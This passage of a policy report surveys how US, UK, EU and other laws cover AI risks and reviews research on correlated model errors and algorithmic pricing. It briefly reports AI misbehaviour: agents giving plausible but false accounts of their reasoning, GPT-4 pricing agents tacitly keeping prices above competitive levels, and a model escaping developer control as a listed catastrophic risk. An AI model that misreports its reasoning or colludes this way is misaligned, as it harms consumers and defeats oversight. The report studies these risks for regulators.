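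**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has used this power to build a body of data security rules case by case, mostly through settlements that require better security and outside audits. It has also made companies delete models developed from illegally collected data. The institute suggests that the FTC could treat careless AI development the same way.

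The FTC can also demand confidential information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It did so in September 2025, when it questioned seven companies about companion chatbots. But consumer law is not well suited to risks such as weapons development, because the main victims may not be consumers of the product.

The remaining authorities are weaker. A government committee can review foreign investment in AI companies, but that has little to do with how they build models. The Energy Department might argue that a model able to work out nuclear weapon designs falls under the Atomic Energy Act. The Justice Department might sue to stop the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but the statute covers those who "knowingly" assist, and a developer could say it had no such knowledge. Copyright law could stop large training runs, though that isn't its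 purpose. The maximum damages are $150,000 per work, so a developer that infringed the copyright of 100,000 books could owe $15 billion.

Each of these laws covers part of what a frontier developer does, such as a foreign sale, a federal contract or a misleading product. None was designed to regulate a company that trains a model in the United States and uses it only internally. State law now goes further than federal law in that case.

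### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents.

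They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law is unusual in covering some risks that arise before there is any product. But it gives California only information, not the power to refuse a licence, stop a training run or order a company to withdraw a model. Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

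The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a single incident that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and that happens in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This definition would exclude the ten lenders in the earlier example, however many people they turned away, and a slow loss of trust in public information.

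New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law and has the same revenue threshold. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

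### Whether agencies will act and courts will agree

All four studies rely on legal texts or scholarship about them. These sources can show that a power plausibly exists, but judges decide whether to uphold it and officials decide whether to use it.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts*, Murdick and Daniels (2024) saw the ruling as a serious obstacle to regulating AI. It matters more for AI than for most subjects because older statutes don't mention AI, so agencies have to argue that the statutes' general wording covers it. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues expected the ruling but published before it, so some of their 80 recommendations are probably riskier now than when they wrote them.

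Officials may also choose not to use a power they clearly have. In 2023 four federal enforcement bodies, including the FTC and the Justice Department, said that existing law applies to automated systems. Two years later President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a practice harms one group more than others, without proof that anyone intended the harm. Discrimination by software often takes this form. His order did not change the civil rights statutes, so someone studying only their text would have missed the change in enforcement.

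The government can also use existing law to require a licence when a newer policy does not. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and a passage quoted by the Center for American Progress said that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic under export law. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of export controls backs the review. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Trump has since said existing law is enough to deal with AI threats, while experts warn that the older emergency tools are untested on frontier models.

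Expertise and legal authority can also belong to different agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests frontier models by agreement with developers but has no authority to restrict them. The Bureau of Industry and Security has that authority, but testing models is not its main job. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends giving the center the lead role in evaluation. That would help with the bureau's capacity gap, but it would not extend export law to models that stay in the country.

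### Who is in charge of which risk

The table below matches some of the main risks to the US bodies that come closest to covering them. The entries in the last column are judgments, and a court ruling or a fuller inventory of federal powers could change several of them. "None on paper" means a regulator has both the responsibility and the power to act, so the outcome depends on enforcement.

| Risk | US body in charge | Its power | Kind of gap |
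|---|---|---|---|
| AI fails in an aircraft or in air traffic control | FAA | Certify aircraft, set safety rules, run air traffic control | Capacity gap: too few AI experts and no agreed tests |
| Medical software changes as it learns | FDA | Require evidence of safety before sale | Capacity gap: standard trials fit poorly |
| A chatbot deceives its users | FTC and state attorneys general | Sue the company; the FTC can also demand information | None on paper |
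| One lender's software discriminates | Financial regulators and the Justice Department | Examine the lender and enforce fair-lending law | None on paper |
| Many lenders share a model and reject the same people | Each lender's own regulator | Examine lenders one at a time | Aggregation gap |
| Many banks depend on one AI developer | Financial Stability Oversight Council | Identify the threat, but not place a nonfinancial company under supervision | Power gap, unless bank regulators can reach the developer as a supplier |
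| A developer gives foreigners access to a dangerous model | Bureau of Industry and Security | Require a licence | Capacity gap: the bureau is not mainly a testing body |
| A developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download | No clear lead; the bureau comes closest | Export controls, which mostly exempt published software | Power gap |
| A model causes harm during training or internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Receive reports and seek fines, but not stop the work | Power gap |
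| Trust in public information slowly declines | None | None over the problem as a whole | Probably a mandate gap |

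## What UK, EU and other countries' law already reaches

The United Kingdom also relies mostly on older laws, in its case because the government decided in March 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators. The European Union instead wrote a new law for AI, with extra duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The two choices leave different gaps. British regulators find it hard to reach a developer whose model other companies build into their products. The EU can reach that developer, but it mostly looks at one model at a time.

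### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The 2023 white paper gave British regulators five principles to apply within their remits: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. It gave them no new powers and did not legally require them to follow the principles. A new "central function" inside government would look across the economy for risks that individual regulators missed.

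The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in February 2024 after a consultation, set out the function's tasks. A team in the science and technology department would keep a register of AI risks, including any that fell between regulators. The government would also review gaps in regulators' powers and remits, set up a steering committee, and spend £10 million on regulators' tools and skills. If the 14 regulators it had asked for AI plans shared that money equally, each would get about £700,000.

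In the same document the government admitted that general-purpose systems don't fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that their developers have the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone in the industry. In its fictional example, an accountancy firm buys recruitment software from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's model. The model learned from biased hiring records, and the software unfairly rejects a candidate. This is a power gap because equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it is the company least able to fix the model.

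According to Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*, the UK government planned to report by the end of 2024 on new duties for developers of highly capable systems. Chambers' *UK AI Bill Loading Considerations for General Counsel* describes a later plan for a bill that would have required companies to submit models to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Neither plan has produced a law, and the institute still tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

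The central function exists, regulators have published their AI plans, and the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to send their AI risks to a central team. But the law firm Osborne Clarke noted in *What is the latest on the UK government's approach to regulating AI?* that an analysis of gaps had been "notably missing" before the government promised one in 2024. The government doesn't appear to have published a full version since, so most public evidence about gaps in British law comes from outside government.

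The UK government announced 37 bills in the King's Speech of May 13, 2026, but none was a general law on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes two relevant bills. One would let companies test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. The other would create an independent regulator for police use of facial recognition, so the government is willing to set up a new body for one use of AI.

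Parliament has also been closing gaps in the law one harm at a time. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots and other AI services that produce illegal content or help people commit certain crimes. Ministers must draft those rules or report on their progress by December 31, 2026. The act also makes it a crime to make or supply an AI model adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse, whether or not anyone has used it. Targeted measures like these are faster to write than a general AI law, but they only address harms that people have already noticed.

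### Testing British law on AI assistants

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, has twice worked with the law firm AWO to look for gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) used AWO's first analysis to argue that people lacked proper protection when AI helped to make decisions about them. The second analysis, from late 2025, covered AI assistants that hold fluent conversations and take on roles such as therapist or lawyer. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, describes its four scenarios:

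- A wellbeing assistant fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse.
- A personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are bad for its user.
- A legal assistant gives wrong advice about a housing or benefits claim, and the user loses income.
- An AI companion gradually moves a user's political opinions towards intolerance.

AWO found significant gaps in all four. Some protections apply only above a threshold. For example, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a product sold for "wellbeing" probably falls outside those rules. Evidence is also hard to get. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of what the assistant did in their case. Users may also have to prove that the developer was careless, and nobody has settled what reasonable care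 means for a chatbot that invents legal advice.

These are lawyers' judgments about invented cases, and they mostly concern whether a victim could get compensation. A regulator might still be able to act where a victim could not win in court. SCL's *When AI Acts* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, stated in guidance issued in March 2026 that this law applies to AI agents. That might help in the case of the assistant that makes bad purchases.

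The political companion is the hardest case and the closest to a systemic risk. A small change in one user's opinions is hard to prove and may not break any law. The same change in millions of users could affect an election, but no individual would have much of a claim.

In *New rules?*, a separate study of how the UK regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions, Davies and Smakman (2024) concluded that Britain could build on its existing system rather than start again. It could give the existing parts, including the central function and the AI Security Institute, a legal basis and enough money and powers. They also suggested an ombudsman to direct complaints to the right regulator. An ombudsman might notice when many regulators were receiving complaints about the same model, which would help with an aggregation gap.

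Davies and Smakman warn against giving safety regulators a second goal of promoting innovation or growth. They think experience in medicines and finance suggests that this can weaken safety without much public benefit. Biber's theory predicts a similar result, because growth is usually easier to measure than an accident that didn't happen. Davies and Smakman's study draws on expert interviews, workshops and earlier research. They accept that none of the three fields is a close match for AI.

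### When a firm can't predict its own software

Most regulation assumes that a firm understands and can control the risks of what it does. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when a firm hands work to an AI agent. The firm sets a goal, but the agent decides how to reach it, and may use other software, make payments or recruit other agents.

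This weakens regulation in three ways. The firm may not know the risks, because the developer knows the model's weak points but not how customers will use it, and customers don't know the weak points. The firm may be unable to prevent a bad decision if the agent acts without asking. It may also be unable to explain the decision afterwards, since an agent's account of its reasoning can be plausible but false. Reed and colleagues examined four sets of rules.

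| Rules | What they require | Why AI agents are a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Online content (UK Online Safety Act, EU Digital Services Act) | Platforms must reduce the risk from illegal or harmful content | The laws assume that a person posts the content |
| Data protection | Organisations must process personal data fairly and lawfully, and show that they do | An organisation may be liable for decisions it can't foresee or explain |
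| UK financial services | Firms must meet broad standards, and senior managers are personally responsible | Managers may have little real control over an agent |
| EU AI Act | Companies must carry out set steps, such as testing and human oversight | A company can complete every step and still miss a risk that nobody predicted |

The wording of the online content rules leaves the clearest gap. Suppose a company tells an agent to promote its business, and the agent gets a platform's own AI to write and post the material. The Online Safety Act covers content that a user generates on the service, and it is unclear whether a user has generated anything in this case. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, faced a related limit when it investigated X. It could examine how the platform handled illegal AI images, but not how the standalone Grok service created them.

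Data protection law has worked better. When the Dutch tax authority's software wrongly marked thousands of people from minority groups as possible fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. But regulators often enforce strict duties less strictly in practice, because they tend to be more lenient with organisations that follow official guidance, and a large fine for one unpredictable failure is hard to justify.

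Reed and colleagues also describe an incentive for firms to monitor their agents less. Close monitoring gives a firm evidence of its own violations, which may count against it under several laws at once. A firm that barely monitors its agents can plausibly say it didn't know.

British regulators are more confident. Four of them, covering competition, finance, data protection and communications, agree that existing legal frameworks apply to AI agents, according to Ashurst's *exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*. Both views can be right, because a law can apply to a firm without changing what its software does. This suggests that, for most harms inside a single firm, the gap is one of power or capacity rather than mandate.

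For whole systems, Reed and colleagues name three new risks.

1. **Correlated behaviour.** Agents that run on similar models may choose the same strategy at the same time without any agreement between their owners.
2. **Concentration.** Many important services may depend on a few cloud and model suppliers, so one failure could stop them all. Rules on banks' technology suppliers deal with part of this in finance, but the equivalent tools in data protection are much more limited.
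3. **Coordination failure.** Agents may interact in ways that none of their owners intended. Macroprudential regulators have tools for failures of coordination, but the tools focus on human behaviour.

The first risk is less new than they suggest. Depositors in a bank run don't need to agree on anything, which contradicts the claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. AI agents could make the same kind of failure faster and perhaps harder to notice.

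The UK's financial regulator has a formal duty to consider the wider system. Reed and colleagues think the communications and data protection regulators probably consider it too, but that is weaker than a duty. So the financial regulator is responsible for noticing if many trading agents make the same mistake, while perhaps no regulator is responsible for noticing if many content-moderation agents wrongly remove the same kind of political speech.

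Their interim standard is that an AI agent should decide at least as well as a human would. That seems sensible for one firm, but it would miss the ten-lender problem. They also support system-wide monitoring, which would address that problem better.

Microsoft funded the research. The paper's call to regulate AI suppliers goes against the company's obvious interest, but the suggestion that the major suppliers might have to analyse systemic risks themselves, because regulators may lack the expertise, fits that interest better.

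### How the EU singles out certain models

The EU's AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model can enter it in two ways.

1. The developer adds up the computation used in training. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.
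2. Above the threshold, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it can argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks.
3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

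Hacker and colleagues argue that high capabilities alone shouldn't be enough at either stage, and that the model should also have to present a risk that meets the Act's definition. Otherwise, a very capable model with nearly perfect safeguards would still count as a systemic risk.

The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, and to give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models in the systemic-risk category must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They have to keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission can fine companies that don't comply. But the Act lets developers do the testing themselves, without an outside evaluator.

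A code of practice from July 2025 adds detail, naming four risks that developers should examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination isn't on this main list, though a developer might identify it under the code's more general process.

The code's legal weight is uncertain. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) say that developers can use the code as evidence that they comply with the Act, but that only an official technical standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. Their reading is closer to the wording of the Act than that of Hacker and colleagues, who say that following the code creates the presumption. In 2026 the EU removed the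 Commission's power to make a code apply generally, so the code's detailed commitments bind only the companies that sign it.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The main delay in the EU's 2026 amendments was to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those with sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to fixed later dates. The Commission's original proposal would have allowed delays until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendments also gave companies until December 2, 2026 to meet certain rules on labelling AI-generated content, and banned systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

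The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, but the special duties for models with systemic risk stayed in place. The delay still matters for systemic risk because the high-risk rules cover smaller models too. A small model that sorts job applicants for thousands of employers would probably fall below the compute threshold for the special duties, but the high-risk rules would require risk management for that use.

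### Counting users instead of computation

The Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has the extra duties** | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Very large platforms and search engines |
| **Main threshold** | 10²⁵ operations in training | 45 million monthly users |
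| **Risks to assess** | Risks that meet a general definition | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and wellbeing |
| **Must the risk affect the EU market?** | Yes | No |
| **What it can miss** | A weaker model that very many people use | A popular chatbot that isn't part of a platform or search engine |

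Hacker and colleagues prefer the Digital Services Act's approach, partly because a platform's duties last as long as it keeps its users. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a model might stop counting as one of the most advanced when better ones appear, even if just as many hospitals and banks still depend on it.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both apply when a platform builds a model into its service. Under the AI Act's preamble, a very large platform that follows the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met its AI Act duties unless significant new risks appear. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a test of the model alone won't show what happens when a recommendation algorithm spreads the model's errors to millions of people, and an assessment written for human posts may miss the risks the model adds. Hacker and colleagues want one assessment that covers both the model and the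 platform.

### What a compute threshold can and can't do

Training compute is a practical way to decide whom to regulate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while capabilities may be unclear until the model exists. A high compute threshold draws a clear line, spares small firms, and lets a regulator concentrate its staff on a few developers. Such a threshold makes most sense for risks that grow with capability.

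Hacker and colleagues object that less powerful models also cause serious harm. They cite apps that use ordinary image models to create fake nude images, and older AI in banks that keeps failing because of badly maintained software. Developers are also learning to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate guide over time.

The EU's AI Act could allow the Commission to designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if much of the economy depends on it. In deciding, the Commission can consider how many people and businesses use the model, and the Act presumes a large market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But the Commission would still have to show a systemic risk under a definition that focuses on the most advanced capabilities, which may limit this power.

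Any threshold applied to models individually deals poorly with risks that arise when models interact. Agents from five developers could each pass their tests and still cause a market crash together. Lowering the threshold would bring more models under the Act, but each developer would still assess only its own. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable filter for dangerous capabilities but a poor one for correlated failure. To address correlated failure, a regulator needs to know which organisations use which models and how those models behave together.

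### Twenty other legal systems

Few other places have gone as far as the EU. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 "middle powers", including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They define these as economically or politically important jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own. They found 382 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in laws, guidance, strategies and bills as of July 30, 2026.

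Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had at least one provision on assessing systemic risk, but only the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia had put any into binding law. Only the EU and South Korea placed a binding duty on model developers across the whole economy. Brazil's duties apply to courts that use AI and to people who distribute artificial election material, and Australia's apply to suppliers of internet services. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria had bills that would require developers to assess risks, but none had passed.

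South Korea's binding AI law requires companies to assess and manage risks, but Schwab and colleagues found that it has no general system for reporting serious incidents. Voluntary guidelines do ask financial companies to tell their existing supervisor about AI incidents that could become systemic.

Elsewhere, governments mostly made public authorities responsible for assessing systemic risks. Authorities had this duty in 46% of the provisions on systemic risk, and the UK alone accounted for about a third of those provisions. Fewer than a quarter of all the provisions on systemic risk required anyone to share the results with a named authority, so a company could discover a serious risk and have no duty to tell a regulator.

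The study covers legal texts and doesn't examine how officials apply them. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a country without binding rules may still influence developers. The study also left out defence and most laws that don't specifically concern general-purpose AI, so British data protection law can apply to a developer without appearing in the count, and the absence of an AI provision doesn't prove a mandate gap. The researchers built their categories partly from EU law, which made the EU likely to score well.

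The finding about combined risks is harder to dismiss. Every duty to report incidents covered only what the reporting organisation controlled, such as its own model or service. None required an authority to combine reports from different developers and look for the same failure across several models. In the closest exception, a single supervisor was asked to understand which models the firms in its sector were using, and it relied on voluntary reports.

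## Experiments on AI systems that fail or act together

A duty to combine incident reports from several developers would help only if different models tend to fail together. Researchers have found that language models share many mistakes, and that AI pricing agents in simulated markets can keep prices high without any agreement. It is much less clear how often either causes harm in real markets.

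### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human screener, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

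Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm even though together they would hire better people with human screeners. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The second is that a firm does better when the rival that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking. The result follows because the second firm benefits from an independent ranking. If the shared ranking wrongly puts a weak candidate second, the second firm may hire that person, while an independent screener might have caught the mistake.

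Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human screener gets the whole order right half the time and otherwise ranks at random, while the algorithm gets it right 53% of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, their two hires are worth 2.53 in total on average, compared with 2.54 if both use human screeners.

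The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears once the algorithm is right more than about 54% of the time. So the theorem shows that a better algorithm can make hiring worse overall, but not that this happens often or does much harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. An employment regulator would be unlikely to notice the loss, because each firm is content with its choice and no one is responsible for the average quality of hiring.

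### People whom every system fails

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure harm to individuals separately from average quality. The measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

Researchers tested whether models trained on shared data are more likely to fail the same people, using 1,000 German loan contracts and US census survey data on 3.6 million people. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance, either on the same people's records or on records of different people from the same dataset. Sharing the records usually led the models to fail more of the same people, even though average accuracy was nearly the same. The overlap was also greater for individuals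 than for racial groups, so a discrimination audit that only compares groups could miss it.

Sharing a general-purpose model had less consistent effects. Using photographs of celebrities' faces, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared model. Two firms that use the same supplier therefore won't necessarily fail the same people, and much depends on how each firm adapts the model.

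*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit, covering 2020 to 2022, of nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems did each task. The table shows three of the eleven datasets, and its second column of figures is the product of the three systems' error rates.

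| Task | Error rate of the best system | All three wrong, if errors were independent | All three actually wrong | Share of the best system's errors that the other two also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 59% |
| Recognising emotions in faces | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 54% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 32% |

The last column roughly corresponds to *s* in the ten-lender example, so the value of 0.6 used there was not extreme. But this comparison covers three systems rather than ten, and none decides on loans. Expecting systems to fail independently is also a harsh standard, because some cases are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues reply that they had no trouble labelling the faces that every system got wrong.

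Improvements to individual AI systems did little for the people whom every system failed. Cases that every system got wrong made up 27% of the errors that an improving system could have fixed, but only 10% of the errors it did fix. In one year, Amazon's system for judging the tone of text corrected 303 mistakes on one dataset, all on items that at least one competitor already got right.

The comparison with people is more mixed. On images of skin disease, dermatologists agreed with each other, whether right or wrong, even more than the models did. The models' results were more alike on darker skin, while the doctors' were equally alike on all skin tones. A medical regulator that approves one product at a time would see each product's error rate, including on darker skin, but would not see that the products fail the same patients unless it tested them all on the same images.

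### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of language models. It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 13% for random guessing, and 60% of the time on the second, against 33%.

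Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of it.

Random guessing is a weak comparison, because people are drawn to tempting wrong answers too. Kim and colleagues accept that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and that good models may prefer those. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. It compares this with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found in earlier research on human forecasters. The difference is large, but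 its size is uncertain because the figures come from different studies.

Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

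Comparing models in pairs can also understate the risk that all of them fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on pairwise comparisons predicted about 2%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models also did not necessarily give the same wrong answer.

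A regulator might respond by telling firms to use models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this helps less than it seems to. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

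If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the chance that both accept the same false claim is 4% plus 16% times *ρ*, the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models and found that pairing models from different families cut *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26. By the formula, that lowers the shared error from 9.8% to 8.2%. In one of their tests, the shared error fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another it rose slightly. Choosing more accurate models could reduce shared mistakes more than mixing suppliers, even though accurate models have more of their remaining mistakes in common.

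These measurements are cheap. Chen's reported experiments cost about $270, and Kim and colleagues mostly reused published test results. A government body that tests many models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could probably track shared errors without new powers. But it would not know which banks and hospitals use which models, and bank and hospital regulators would not see the shared errors in their ordinary inspections.

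### Job applicants and borrowers

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 60 real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job description. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews (0.75²⁰). When the firms used various language models, about 20% had none. If every firm had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have had none, because all the firms would have interviewed the same people. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so these figures are not rates of wrongful rejection.

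When each firm could hire only one person, the number of people hired no longer depended on the choice of model. With a single shared model, those who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the same applicants received several offers and could choose between them. But the firms did worse, because the applicants whom human raters scored highest were less likely to be hired.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) turn this into a general defence of monoculture, though Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on its dangers. They point out that even when firms share an algorithm, rejection by one need not mean rejection by all, because the runner-up at the first firm may be first in line at the next. With three candidates and two jobs, one person goes without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If nothing is known about the rankings,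 each candidate's chance of being that person is one in three either way. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

The argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms took everyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms would accept more people. Lending is closer to that case, because a lender can usually approve one more sound borrower without turning another away. The ten-lender problem is therefore more convincing for loans than for jobs.

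New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that few people have studied several firms' algorithms together. One employer's audit would show whether its tool disadvantages women, for example, but not that 20 employers had rejected the same woman.

### High prices without an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have produced the best results. Without communicating, they learned to charge more than competitive prices. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

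Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, which made some economists doubt that firms would use it. Language models don't have this problem. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two competing firms an agent running on GPT-4 and told it to maximise long-run profit. In each of 300 rounds, the agents saw past prices and their own firm's sales and profits, wrote notes for their next turn and set a price. They could not exchange messages and were not told that their competitor was an AI.

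In this market, each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm would gain in a single round by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92, sell nearly a quarter fewer units and make about 50% more profit.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. One repeated that the agent should protect profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but were considerably higher with the first, and profits came close to those of a monopoly.

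To find out why, the researchers restarted the simulation at earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. The agents also tended to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, more strongly under the profit-focused instructions. An August 2026 update reports similar results with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the firms used different algorithms.

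### Why competition law may not reach it

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between competitors, so a firm that charges a high price on its own initiative, or follows a rival's increase, generally doesn't break rules against price-fixing. Investigators usually look for meetings, messages or some other sign of a common plan, but there was none in Fish and colleagues' experiment. They quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute because a business may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned.

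This is a power gap because prices are within a competition authority's remit, and it may be able to see that they are high, but the conduct can fall outside the legal definition of an offence. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes high algorithmic prices from collusion, in which several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up. A law against all high prices set by algorithms would also cover high prices that result from ordinary market power. Banning certain instructions instead would be hard to put into law, since the wording that raised prices most in the experiment only told the agent to protect profit.

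Firms can be required to understand their tools better. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Better understanding would help investigators, but if the firms hadn't agreed to collude, there would still be no agreement between them. A regulator that tested one pricing agent alone would find nothing wrong. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

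### Petrol stations and rents

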